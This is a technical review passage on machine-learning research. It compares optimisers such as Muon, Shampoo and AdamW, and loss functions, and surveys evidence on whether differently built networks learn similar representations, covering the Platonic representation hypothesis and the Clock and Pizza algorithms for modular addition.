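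The winner, Distributed Shampoo, trained about 28% faster on average than a tuned relative of AdamW. Shampoo is closely related to Muon, which was not entered. Without running averages, Shampoo's update becomes PQᵀ. The win supports the finding that matrix-based optimisers are faster, and the measured times include the extra time they take per step. But Shampoo was the fastest entry on only two tasks and took more than twice as long as the best entry on translation. Only one entry, a version of Adam, reliably trained ResNet-50 to the target within the time allowed. The 28% average also counts a failed run as if it had reached the target just after the deadline, so it depends partly on the deadlines the organisers set.

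Schedule-Free AdamW won a second contest, which allowed no tuning for individual tasks, with an average gain of about 8%. It does not need a schedule for lowering the learning rate.

The best evidence for much larger language models comes from NVIDIA's *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026). The team trained mixture-of-experts models with 30 billion weights on 3 trillion tokens, and models with 72 billion weights on 1 trillion. The table shows the models' benchmark scores in percent.

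| Weights | Optimiser | Tokens per batch | MMLU | Coding | Mathematics | Everyday reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 73.4 | 62.2 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 25 million | 73.7 | 62.2 | 82.5 | 82.4 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 | 82.3 |
| 30 billion | Muon | 75 million | 74.0 | 61.9 | 81.5 | 82.6 |
| 72 billion | AdamW | 25 million | 74.6 | 59.0 | 84.0 | 82.7 |
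| 72 billion | Muon | 50 million | 74.9 | 63.5 | 80.8 | 83.3 |

Muon's clearest benefit is that it tolerated larger batches, which can let a developer with enough chips finish training sooner. Khona and colleagues report that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon trained the 72-billion-weight model to a lower loss with twice AdamW's batch size. The benchmark scores are less decisive, because at 72 billion weights Muon scored 4.5 points higher than AdamW on coding but 3.3 lower on mathematics, with only one result for each optimiser.

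Khona and colleagues also did not tune the settings separately for each optimiser. They adjusted the learning rate so that both optimisers changed the weights by a similar amount per step, which saves compute but does not guarantee that either rate was the best. They raised the batch size gradually at the start of the larger-batch runs only, so the runs compared at 72 billion weights differ in that schedule too.

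These results don't necessarily contradict the forecast from Wen and colleagues. A batch of 25 million tokens is almost 50 times as large as the one they chose for AdamW in their smallest models, and Muon may keep its advantage in large models only with very large batches. *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts the shrinking speedup with other estimates from 2025, including one that Muon matched AdamW with 52% of the compute. The paper examines whether Muon changes the exponent of the scaling law or only its constant. If Muon improved the exponent, its advantage would grow with scale, whereas Wen and colleagues found that it shrank.

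### How the optimiser selects a solution

Different optimisers can reach different solutions even on a tiny problem. If a linear model is trained to map the input (2, 1) to the target 2, gradient descent from zero reaches the coefficients (0.8, 0.4). Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, derive where simplified versions of Adam and Muon end up on such problems if their steps gradually shrink to zero. The simplified Adam moves both coefficients by the same amount and reaches about (0.67, 0.67), the solution whose largest coefficient is smallest. The simplified Muon reaches (0.8, 0.4), as gradient descent does, because the gradient from a single example has only one singular value, and rescaling that value does not change the gradient's direction. On a new input of (0, 1), the Adam solution gives about 0.67 and the Muon solution gives 0.4.

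*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends this kind of result to a class of nonlinear classifiers. Both optimisers lead towards a wide margin between the classes, relative to the largest single weight for Adam and to the largest singular value of any weight matrix for Muon. The proof assumes that training classifies every example correctly and that the weights settle into a fixed direction. It shows that the optimiser can affect the final solution, but it does not show which solution will do better on new data.

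### Common, rare and misleading features

When the gradient has several singular values, Muon also changes the order in which a network learns. In a deep linear network, gradient descent from small weights learns the strongest pattern in the data first, then the weaker ones. A simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that this slower, sequential learning can help, because a network that learns simple solutions first may find structure that it would miss with a faster optimiser.

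They tested this on MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each training image also contained one bright pixel whose position depended on the digit, so either the shape or the pixel was enough to identify the label. They trained a small convolutional network with either SGD or Muon and tested it on digits without the pixel. The SGD network relied on shape alone for longer and reached a higher peak accuracy on this test. When they put the pixel for one digit on an image of another, the SGD network ended up following the shape more often, while the Muon network more often followed the pixel.

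The result reversed when the pixel was bright enough to become the strongest pattern in the data. SGD then learned the pixel first, and Muon did better on digits without it. This comparison uses peak accuracies during training, so an experimenter would need some images without the pixel to know when to stop.

A second experiment tested whether a network learns a rule shared by several tasks. The network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, each with its own linear layer, and they all shared one hidden layer. Each kind of input encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, but the correct output for each number was always the same. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairings of input and output. Networks trained with SGD and with a simplified Muon both fitted those pairings perfectly. The SGD network gave the right answers for the other 35 too, while the Muon network mostly failed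 on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had about four large singular values, as many as the task needs. The Muon network's had many more, which suggests that the Muon network had memorised each pairing separately.

The second experiment used exact singular values and no running average of gradients, so it did not test Muon as developers use it. Both experiments also compared Muon mainly with SGD, but language-model developers usually choose between Muon and AdamW.

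Other experiments favour Muon, especially when useful information is rare. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained a network on digits that appeared in their usual colours 99% of the time. All the optimisers did almost perfectly on the usual colours, but Muon did better on the exceptions, most clearly early in training. Muon also did better on rare classes in a set of small photographs where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones.

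Their theory for a linear model explains the early advantage. Suppose three classes make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the examples, with the noise level they use for illustration. By the time the simplified Muon has fully learned the pattern for the rarest class, the pattern for the most common class has reached 77% of its final strength. With gradient descent, the rarest class has reached only 53% when the most common class reaches 77%. Both methods reach the same solution with enough training, so Muon's advantage on rare classes is temporary in this model.

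The conflicting results can be explained by which feature is stronger. Colour is the dominant pattern in the coloured digits, so an optimiser that learns strong patterns first relies on it and neglects shape. In the experiment with a faint pixel, shape is the stronger pattern, so the same tendency keeps the network from relying on the misleading pixel. Learning features at equal speeds helps when the useful feature is weak or rare, but can hurt when the weak feature is misleading. Web text surely contains both cases, and developers rarely know in advance which one applies.

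### Fine-tuning after pretraining

Optimisers can also affect how well a model adapts to new tasks. In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a ResNet and a vision transformer on ImageNet and two GPT-2-style language models on web text. They used the same tuning procedure and training budget for each optimiser. The Muon models performed better than the Adam models on corrupted images and text, and also when trained further on new tasks. Their hidden layers also spread information over more directions, which may leave more features available for new tasks.

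Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that the fine-tuning gap between Muon and AdamW depends on the amount of pretraining. They pretrained models with 30 to 600 million weights in nearly 600 runs, then ran 29,000 fine-tuning experiments on mathematics, instructions and music. After each experiment, they measured the loss on both the new task and the original kind of text, because a model can learn a new task well but become much worse at predicting the original text.

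Muon always gave a lower pretraining loss than AdamW. With little pretraining data, it gave a better trade-off between learning and forgetting, but with enough data AdamW overtook it. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW moved ahead at 320 pretraining tokens per weight for the smallest model and at 10 for the largest. AdamW still overtook Muon when the pretraining settings were chosen for the best results after fine-tuning rather than for the lowest pretraining loss. Ruan and colleagues judged transfer only by performance on the new task, which may explain part of the conflict between the two papers.

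Li and colleagues suggest that a prediction survives fine-tuning more easily when the gap between the correct token's score and the average wrong score is large relative to the spread of the wrong scores. If the correct score is 10 and the wrong scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, this ratio is (10 − 4)/2 = 3. In their models, Muon gave a higher ratio than AdamW with little data and a lower ratio with a lot of data. Their proof compares only one step of a simplified Muon with plain gradient descent, so it supports this explanation but does not establish it for AdamW.

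The optimiser used for fine-tuning matters too. Qu and colleagues pretrained two 561-million-weight models, one with Muon and one with Adam, then fine-tuned each model with each optimiser at its best learning rate. The table shows perplexity (the exponential of the loss) as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning, so lower is better.

| | Pretrained with Muon | Pretrained with Adam |
|---|---|---|
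| Fine-tuned with Muon | 0.716 | 0.719 |
| Fine-tuned with Adam | 0.739 | 0.710 |

Switching from Muon to Adam for fine-tuning raises the first model's score by 0.023 and lowers the second's by 0.009, a difference of 0.032 between the two effects. Each model did better when fine-tuned with the optimiser used to pretrain it. Developers pretrained most open models with Adam, so fine-tuning tests on downloaded models will tend to favour it. Li and colleagues also found that models pretrained with AdamW did better when fine-tuned with it, but neither optimiser was consistently better for fine-tuning models pretrained with Muon.

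LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them, halved the interaction to 0.016. Qu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, which Meta had pretrained with AdamW, on mathematics problems. When they trained all the weights, Adam scored 61.7% and Muon 57.4%. With LoRA, both scored 59.6%, so Muon's score rose by about as much as Adam's fell. This fits their view that a mismatched optimiser disrupts what the model has already learned, and that smaller changes to the weights disrupt it less.

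### Cross-entropy, squared loss and binary loss

The loss function determines the gradient, which the optimiser uses to update the network's weights. A classifier produces a score for each class. Cross-entropy, the usual loss, converts the scores to probabilities with softmax and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Binary cross-entropy treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, so an image can have several labels. Squared loss averages the squared differences between the scores and their targets, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

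The three losses respond differently to the same change. With three classes, suppose the correct score rises from 2 to 4 and the other two stay at 0:

| Loss | Correct score of 2 | Correct score of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Binary cross-entropy | 1.51 | 1.40 |
| Squared loss | 0.33 | 3.00 |

Both kinds of cross-entropy reward the higher score, while squared loss penalises it for overshooting the target. Despite this penalty, squared loss was at least as accurate as cross-entropy in 22 of the 28 combinations of network and dataset that Hui and Belkin (2020) tested in *Evaluation of Neural Architectures Trained with Square Loss vs Cross-Entropy*. This was true of 12 of 14 language tasks and 7 of 8 speech tasks, but only 3 of 6 image tasks.

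Each score was an average over five seeds, and many of the differences were tiny, though a few were larger. On one speech dataset, squared loss cut the share of wrong words from 10.6% to 9.8%, but the gain shrank to 0.3 points when it was limited to the same number of epochs as cross-entropy. Hui and Belkin took most settings from earlier papers, which had chosen them for cross-entropy, and this favours cross-entropy. But they also adjusted the learning rate for squared loss and rescaled that loss when there were many classes, which favours squared loss. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the two losses perform similarly than that either one is better.

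Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, tuned nine losses separately and trained ResNet-50 eight times with each. They also tested the trained networks on eight other image datasets, both by freezing the network and training only a simple classifier on its final features, and by training the whole network further. Cosine softmax, one of the losses in the table, depends on the angle between an image's features and each class's weights, not on their size.

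| Pretraining loss | ImageNet | Car models, frozen | CIFAR-100, frozen | Eight datasets, all weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.0% | 60.3% | 76.9% | 86.2% |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing | 77.6% | 54.8% | 75.2% | 86.3% |
| Binary cross-entropy | 77.9% | 56.1% | 75.7% | 86.3% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 36.7% | 71.3% | 85.1% |
| Squared loss | 77.2% | 15.3% | 56.3% | 85.6% |

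As with Muon, a better score on the original task did not predict better transfer. Ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest ImageNet accuracy, but its frozen features were usually the most useful for other tasks. Kornblith and colleagues found that the losses with higher ImageNet accuracy pulled images of the same class closer together in the last layers. This makes ImageNet classes easier to separate but discards differences within a class, such as those between two models of car. Earlier layers were very similar under every loss, which helps explain why the choice of loss made little difference when all the weights were fine-tuned.

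### Next-token prediction and diffusion

Language models can also learn from the same text with a different prediction task. A masked diffusion model generates text by filling in blanks over several passes. In training, the program hides a random share t of a passage's tokens, and the network predicts them from the visible tokens on both sides:

Loss = (1/t) × sum of −log p(hidden token | visible tokens)

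The difference between next-token and diffusion training matters most when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat old text. A next-token model gets the same prediction problems each time it trains on a passage. With three tokens, it predicts the first from nothing, the second from the first, and the third from the first two. A diffusion model may have to predict each token from any of the four possible subsets of the other two, which makes 12 problems instead of three. The number of problems more than doubles with each added token, so repeating a long passage almost always gives the model new ones.

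*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compares 100 diffusion models with 100 next-token models, varying the amount of unique text, model size and number of epochs. When unique text was limited, diffusion models could reach a lower loss on new text, and the improvement carried over to other tasks. The paper attributes this to diffusion models learning to predict tokens in many different orders.

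If that explanation is right, diffusion resembles augmentation, and next-token models might get the same benefit another way. An experimenter can hide random input tokens from a next-token model too, or use dropout and stronger weight decay. Bello and colleagues found that longer training hurt an image-recognition ResNet until they added regularisation. A next-token model trained on the same text many times, with a recipe designed for a single pass, may fail for the same reason, and its failure would then be weak evidence about next-token prediction itself.

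The usual comparison between diffusion and next-token language models changes the architecture as well as the loss, because a diffusion model's attention covers the whole passage rather than only earlier tokens. Comparing their losses also favours next-token models, because the diffusion loss is only an upper limit on how badly the model predicts the text. If the diffusion model still has the lower loss, it does predict the text better.

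A factorial experiment could separate these explanations by training diffusion and next-token models on repeated text, with weak and strong regularisation tuned for each. If strong regularisation closed the gap between them, diffusion's advantage would come mostly from a part of the training recipe that next-token models can also use. If the gap remained, the prediction task or the wider attention would be the more likely cause. Training next-token models on many different token orders could help to tell those two apart.

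## Whether differently built networks learn the same thing

Most comparisons of architectures, training recipes and datasets measure which network scores higher. Networks with equal scores can still make different mistakes, represent their inputs differently or compute their answers differently. Even networks that differ greatly make very similar predictions on their training data. The effect of architecture is clearer in their mistakes on new data and in their hidden layers.

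### Four kinds of sameness

| What two networks have in common | What researchers compare | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | Average results on a test | Difference in accuracy |
| The same answers | Results on each example | Agreement corrected for chance |
| Similar representations | Numbers in the hidden layers | Overlap between nearest neighbours |
| The same algorithm | Steps from input to output | Fit of a proposed formula |

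Raw agreement between accurate networks is misleading, since two networks that are usually right will usually agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance. Two classifiers agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right on 90% of the images and their errors are unrelated, e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

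| Images that both get wrong | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
| 1 | 82% | 0 |
| 5 | 90% | 0.44 |
| 10 | 100% | 1 |

A positive κ still doesn't show that two networks work alike, because some of the agreement between any two networks comes from the difficulty of the examples. Suppose 80 of 100 images are easy enough that both networks classify them correctly, and each network has an independent 50% chance of failing on each of the other 20. Both will fail on about five, which gives a κ of 0.44.

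### Tracing training through predictions

Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, compared networks by their predictions, so any two classifiers can be placed in the same space. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and ten classes. A network's ten probabilities for an image sum to one, so nine numbers per image, or 450,000 in all, describe its predictions completely. Each saved copy of a network is therefore one point in a 450,000-dimensional space. Training starts near a point that Mao and colleagues call ignorance, where every class has a probability of 10%, and moves towards the truth, where the correct class has 100%.

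They measure the distance between two networks with predictions p and q as

d = −(1/N) Σₙ log Σ_c √(pₙ(c) qₙ(c))

where n runs over the N images and c over the classes. Identical predictions give a distance of zero. If one network gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.5 each, the distance for that image is 0.11. Because some networks learn faster than others, Mao and colleagues compare them at equal progress from ignorance to truth, not after equal numbers of steps.

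Researchers trained 2,296 networks with different architectures, sizes, optimisers, learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay, augmentation and seeds. They saved each network about 70 times, which gave 151,407 points, and then mapped these points in as few dimensions as possible. They measured how well the map preserved the distances between points using "explained stress", which resembles the share of variance explained. Three dimensions captured 76% of the explained stress, and 50 captured 98%.

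These figures are impressive for networks as different as fully connected ones and vision transformers, but part of the result is less surprising. The first dimension mainly reflects a network's remaining distance from the truth, which is half its training loss, and every network that learns the task has to reduce that distance.

The networks' paths within this small region differ mainly by architecture. When Mao and colleagues grouped the paths by distance, the groups largely matched the architectures, with convolutional networks on one side and fully connected networks and vision transformers on the other. The optimiser and batch size mattered less than architecture, and weight decay made little difference. Among convolutional networks, the paths of those trained with Adam were more similar to each other than to the paths of those trained with SGD.

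This ranking depends on which settings the experiment covers. The architectures varied widely, but the only optimisers were Adam and two versions of SGD. The choice of optimiser might have had a larger effect if the experiment had included more of them, such as Muon. A smaller experiment on ImageNet cannot separate the effects of architecture and optimiser, because its ResNets used SGD and its vision transformers used a variant of Adam.

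The networks differ more on test images. Median training error was at most 1.5% for every architecture, but median test error ranged from 9.6% for a large ResNet to 39.7% for fully connected networks. Three dimensions captured 63% of explained stress on test predictions, compared with 76% on training predictions. Data augmentation also had a larger effect on test predictions, splitting the fully connected networks and the vision transformers into two sets of paths each.

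### Why so few dimensions are enough

Deep networks can fit even random labels, so a lack of flexibility cannot explain why their paths stay in such a small region. In their 2025 analysis, Mao and colleagues trace it to the data, using linear regression, where they can derive the path exactly. Gradient descent reduces the error along each independent direction in the data according to

error after t steps = (1 − αλ)ᵗ × starting error

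where α is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the inputs vary in that direction. With αλ = 0.1, only 0.5% of the error remains after 50 steps. With αλ = 0.001, 95% remains. If a few directions have large values of λ and the rest have tiny ones, every run moves mostly along the same few directions.

Mao and colleagues find that real data has this structure, with λ falling steeply in photographs, text and recordings of birds. Their theory also predicts that the region will have more dimensions if training lasts longer or the starting weights are large compared with the weights that solve the task.

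The derivation applies to linear models and related methods, not to deep networks. The reason to think it is relevant to deep networks is that linear models trained on CIFAR-10 move through a similar region, even though they cannot fit the data completely. The derivation plausibly explains the shared region, but not why different architectures take distinct paths through it.

### Phases in language model training

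In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025), Michaelov, Levy and Bergen looked for a similar pattern in language models. They analysed 1,418 saved copies from different models, seeds and points in training. They trained 18 of the models themselves, using six seeds each for the transformer Pythia, the linear model Mamba and the recurrent network RWKV. For each seed, they trained all three architectures on the same text in the same order.

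The researchers tried to predict the log-probability that a model gives to a word from three simple statistics:

- how common the word is;
- how often it follows the previous four words in a large corpus;
- how close its meaning is to that of the words before it.

The models went through the same phases during training. At first their predictions mostly followed word frequency. At the height of this phase, the three statistics explained 86% to 98% of the variation in log-probabilities, depending on the model. The influence of frequency then fell as that of the preceding words grew, until both levelled off. After the earliest training steps, the statistics always explained at least half of the variation, even for a Pythia model with 12 billion weights.

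From step 80 onwards, the log-probabilities from the 18 matched models correlated with each other at 0.93 or higher, across both seeds and architectures. Word frequency alone could produce much of this correlation. If the three statistics explained 80% of the variation in two models in the same way, and the remaining 20% were unrelated, the correlation would be 0.80. For it to reach 0.93, the remaining parts would have to correlate at 0.65, so the models would share much, but far from all, of what these statistics leave unexplained.

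The explained share fell furthest in the largest Pythia models, during the phase when they began to beat smaller ones on benchmarks. The simple statistics therefore work best as a description of what models have in common before they become very capable. Michaelov and colleagues also trained their Mamba and RWKV models on only about 2 billion tokens, and tested all the models on words within single sentences. Such short contexts would not reveal linear models' difficulty with retrieval. The loss-to-loss curves shared by Llama and Mamba don't show it either.

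### Shared mistakes and shared data

If deployed language models make the same mistakes, using one to check another catches fewer errors than one would expect from their separate accuracies. Suppose two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly. Both fail on 1% of questions if their errors are unrelated, but on 5% if κ is 0.44.

Researchers can also compare how often two models choose the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. If there are three wrong options and the models choose at random, they will match a third of the time when both are wrong. They will match more often if one wrong option is more tempting than the others, even without any direct link between the models. For example, if both pick the same wrong option 60% of the time and each of the other two 20% of the time, they will match 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 44% of the time.

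Models trained on shared data can make the same mistakes because they pick up the same habits of language. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier findings that large models keep predicting common word sequences, and words related to the context, even where these are wrong. This can happen even when developers use different documents. The researchers found that word statistics from a corpus a model had not trained on explained its predictions almost as well as statistics from its own training corpus.

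In the image experiments, a network's architecture affected which images it got wrong, even though all the CIFAR-10 networks trained on the same photographs. Mao and colleagues found that fully connected networks made the same kinds of mistakes as each other, while convolutional networks were generally right on the same images as each other.

To separate the effects of architecture and training data in language models, researchers would need to train at least two architectures on each of two corpora. They could then compare κ for pairs of models that share only a corpus with κ for pairs that share only an architecture to see which matters more. They cannot make this comparison with deployed models whose developers do not disclose the training data, and most deployed models also share a broad design.

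### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known argument that networks converge internally comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and even on different kinds of input are approaching one shared statistical model of reality. The argument has four premises:

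1. Images, text and other data are measurements of the same underlying world.
2. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer possible solutions.
3. Larger networks are more likely to find the best of these solutions.
4. Deep networks prefer simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further.

Huh and colleagues also derive what the shared representation could be in an idealised world. Some networks learn by judging whether two observations occurred close together in time. The best such network makes the dot product of two representations equal, up to a constant, to

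log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

This is large when a and b occur together more often than chance would predict. If each has a probability of 0.1 and the pair has a probability of 0.05, the value is log 5, or about 1.6. If every event corresponds to exactly one image and one caption, and neither loses any information, these probabilities are the same for images and text, so both networks learn the same similarities.

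Real captions lose information, as Huh and colleagues acknowledge. Their example is a belief in freedom of speech, which is easy to write down but hard to show in an image. The fourth premise also requires the same solutions to be simple for different networks. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that fully connected and convolutional linear networks are biased towards different solutions to the same problem. Optimisers also differ in their biases. Premises 2 and 3 might overcome these differences, but only if the remaining solutions are similar enough.

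### Measuring similar representations

To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. For each item, they found its k nearest neighbours in each model's representation and measured the overlap:

overlap = (1/n) Σᵢ |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

S_A(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in model A, and n is the number of items. An item contributes 0.2 if two of its ten neighbours are the same in both models. Unrelated models would score about k/(n − 1), which is about 0.01 for the ten neighbours and 1,024 image–caption pairs that Huh and colleagues used.

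Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, but the highest score was only 0.16. Although that is 16 times the chance level, more than eight in ten neighbours differed. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this mismatch is noise or a real difference.

In a separate comparison of 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were also more alike. Sixty of the 78 were ResNets trained without labels on many collections of images, some of them synthetic, so the weaker models may have differed partly because they were trained on unusual data.

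Every vision model in the image–caption experiment was a vision transformer, and the language models were transformers too. The experiment therefore tests whether transformers learn similar representations from different training data and objectives, but it provides little evidence about the effect of architecture. Their shared design could be part of the reason their representations are similar.

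### Criticism and replication in 2026

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity measures rise with model size even for unrelated networks. One of these is centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which compares the complete tables of similarities between items, K and L, after subtracting averages:

CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

The similarity score expected by chance rises as the representations get wider relative to the number of items. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more pairs that could match by chance.

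To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairs of images and captions, repeated the whole calculation and counted only the similarity above the level that shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between CKA and language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models are becoming more similar in which items they place close together, but not in how they arrange the items overall.

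*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) then questioned the agreement on neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, an item's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree simply because no closer items are available. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million items, the overlap between the models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they counted the nearest 1% of items instead.

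Part of this fall is expected, because matching ten neighbours out of 15 million is a far stricter test than matching ten out of 1,024. But pairs of language models, and pairs of vision models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so the stricter test alone does not explain why agreement between image and text models nearly disappeared. Image and text models seem to share broad categories but organise the details differently. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

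Koepke and colleagues also found that the original study's trend did not continue in stronger language models than those it tested when ability was measured by reasoning benchmarks. The trend partly continued when ability was measured by HellaSwag scores or by how well the models predicted ordinary text.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that Gröger and colleagues had changed two things at once, because neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore tested a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connected all the items in each model into a tree with the smallest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This overlap rose with model size even after correction for chance, but the trend weakened when the lengths of the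 links also had to match.

That tree is less global than it sounds. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that it always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and that such links made up about 88% of the links shared by the image and text models. They also challenge the correction by Gröger and colleagues, which subtracts the chance level of a best match. That level grows with the number of dimensions a representation effectively uses, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a trend of 0.68 into −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead of the best-matching ones, the corrected trend kept its original direction.

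Agreement on broad neighbourhoods has held up in these tests, fine-grained agreement between image and text models has mostly failed, and whether the overall arrangement converges remains unsettled. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that methods based on correlation cannot determine what a representation stands for, a further objection that better statistics cannot remove. If "cow" and "grass" always appear together in the test images, two networks can have matching similarities even if one responds to cows and the other to grass.

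### Inside vision transformers and convolutional networks

Direct comparisons of architectures show clear internal differences. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) used CKA to compare every layer of several vision transformers and ResNets. Representations changed gradually through a vision transformer, so its early and late layers stayed fairly similar. The early and late layers of a ResNet differed much more.

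The lower half of the ResNet's layers resembled roughly the lowest quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled the next third. The transformer's last third was less like any part of the ResNet.

Attention's wide reach is one reason for these differences. Raghu and colleagues measured the distance over which each attention head gathers information and found both short and long distances in the lowest layers. When they kept only the heads with short distances, the representation was most like that of an early ResNet layer, and it became less similar as they included heads with longer distances. Gröger and colleagues showed that raw CKA can be inflated, but the attention distances do not depend on CKA.

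Training data changed this pattern. The large transformers learned to use nearby information in their early layers when pretrained on 300 million images, but not when trained on ImageNet alone, where they also performed much worse. With more data, the transformers therefore came closer to convolutional networks, which use nearby information by design, but the two kinds of network still differed internally.

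The training recipe can also change a network's internals while barely affecting its loss. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small transformers of the same family. They used effective rank to measure how evenly the output matrix uses its available directions. For a matrix with two singular values, the effective rank is 2 if the values are equal and 1.38 if they are 9 and 1.

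Some models with 28 million non-embedding weights had nearly the same loss, but their effective ranks ranged from 40% to 80% of the maximum. Larger batches raised the rank and lower weight decay reduced it. The final hidden representations varied much less. Whether a training recipe appears to change what a network learns can therefore depend on which part of the network one examines.

### One task, two algorithms

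Researchers can sometimes work out a small network's complete algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this for two networks that performed addition that wraps around, as on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 numbers instead of 12. One network was a standard one-layer transformer, and the other had constant attention, which gives every token the same weight.

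Both networks placed the numbers around circles. Number a sits at (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59 and k is a whole number that sets the spacing. The standard transformer adds the two angles, which requires multiplying numbers from both inputs:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

Attention can do this multiplication. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock algorithm.

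Constant attention can only average the two points. The average lies inside the circle, in a direction that depends on a + b, and the feed-forward layer uses that direction to find the answer. This is the Pizza algorithm, and its score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The first factor prevents the network from telling some sums apart with a single circle. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle. The average of 2 and 8 is also the centre, although the two sums differ. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. The network with constant attention answered 32.8% of the questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three.

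Several tests distinguish the two algorithms. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in scores from a single circle, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Small changes to either input also had almost the same effect on this network's scores, as expected from the Pizza algorithm, but this was not true of the standard transformer. When Zhong and colleagues varied attention strength and width, networks switched sharply from one algorithm to the other. Some networks learned other methods that do not use circles.

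*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The idea comes from the Chinese remainder theorem. The remainders after division by 3 and by 5 together identify any number from 0 to 14. For example, only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Each remainder narrows the choice to a set of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number belongs to both sets.

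Since 59 is prime, the networks can do this only approximately. In one Pizza network, a group of neurons responded to numbers about 59/15 ≈ 3.9 apart, so it favoured the correct answer along with others roughly 4, 8 and 12 away. Groups with different spacings favoured different sets of answers, and the correct answer received the highest total. The paper reports the same pattern in a Clock network.

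Both descriptions can be correct. The abstract one explains why both kinds of network use several spacings. Only the more detailed one predicts that a Pizza network will be less certain about inputs on opposite sides of a circle. Whether the architecture changed the algorithm depends on whether one counts that difference.

### The effect of the seed

A difference between architectures means more when it is larger than the differences between random seeds of one architecture. The seed usually has little effect on average predictions, and it usually changes accuracy by only tenths of a point. Mao and colleagues trained ten seeds per configuration and found that networks differing only in their starting weights followed very similar paths. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the usual path when trained on the correct labels.

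Language models gave a similar result. Michaelov and colleagues found almost identical phases across seeds, but one copy of a GPT-2-style model, saved late in training, behaved very differently from the rest. A comparison based on that copy alone would have suggested a large effect that the other seeds do not show.

The seed may matter more for which algorithm a network learns. Zhong and colleagues report that small changes in starting weights or hyperparameters can lead networks trained on the same additions to different algorithms. All of these networks can be nearly perfect at the task, so the difference would not show in their scores. Comparing one Clock network with one Pizza network is therefore not enough to show that attention caused the change. The algorithm also shifts systematically as the strength of attention varies, which is stronger evidence.
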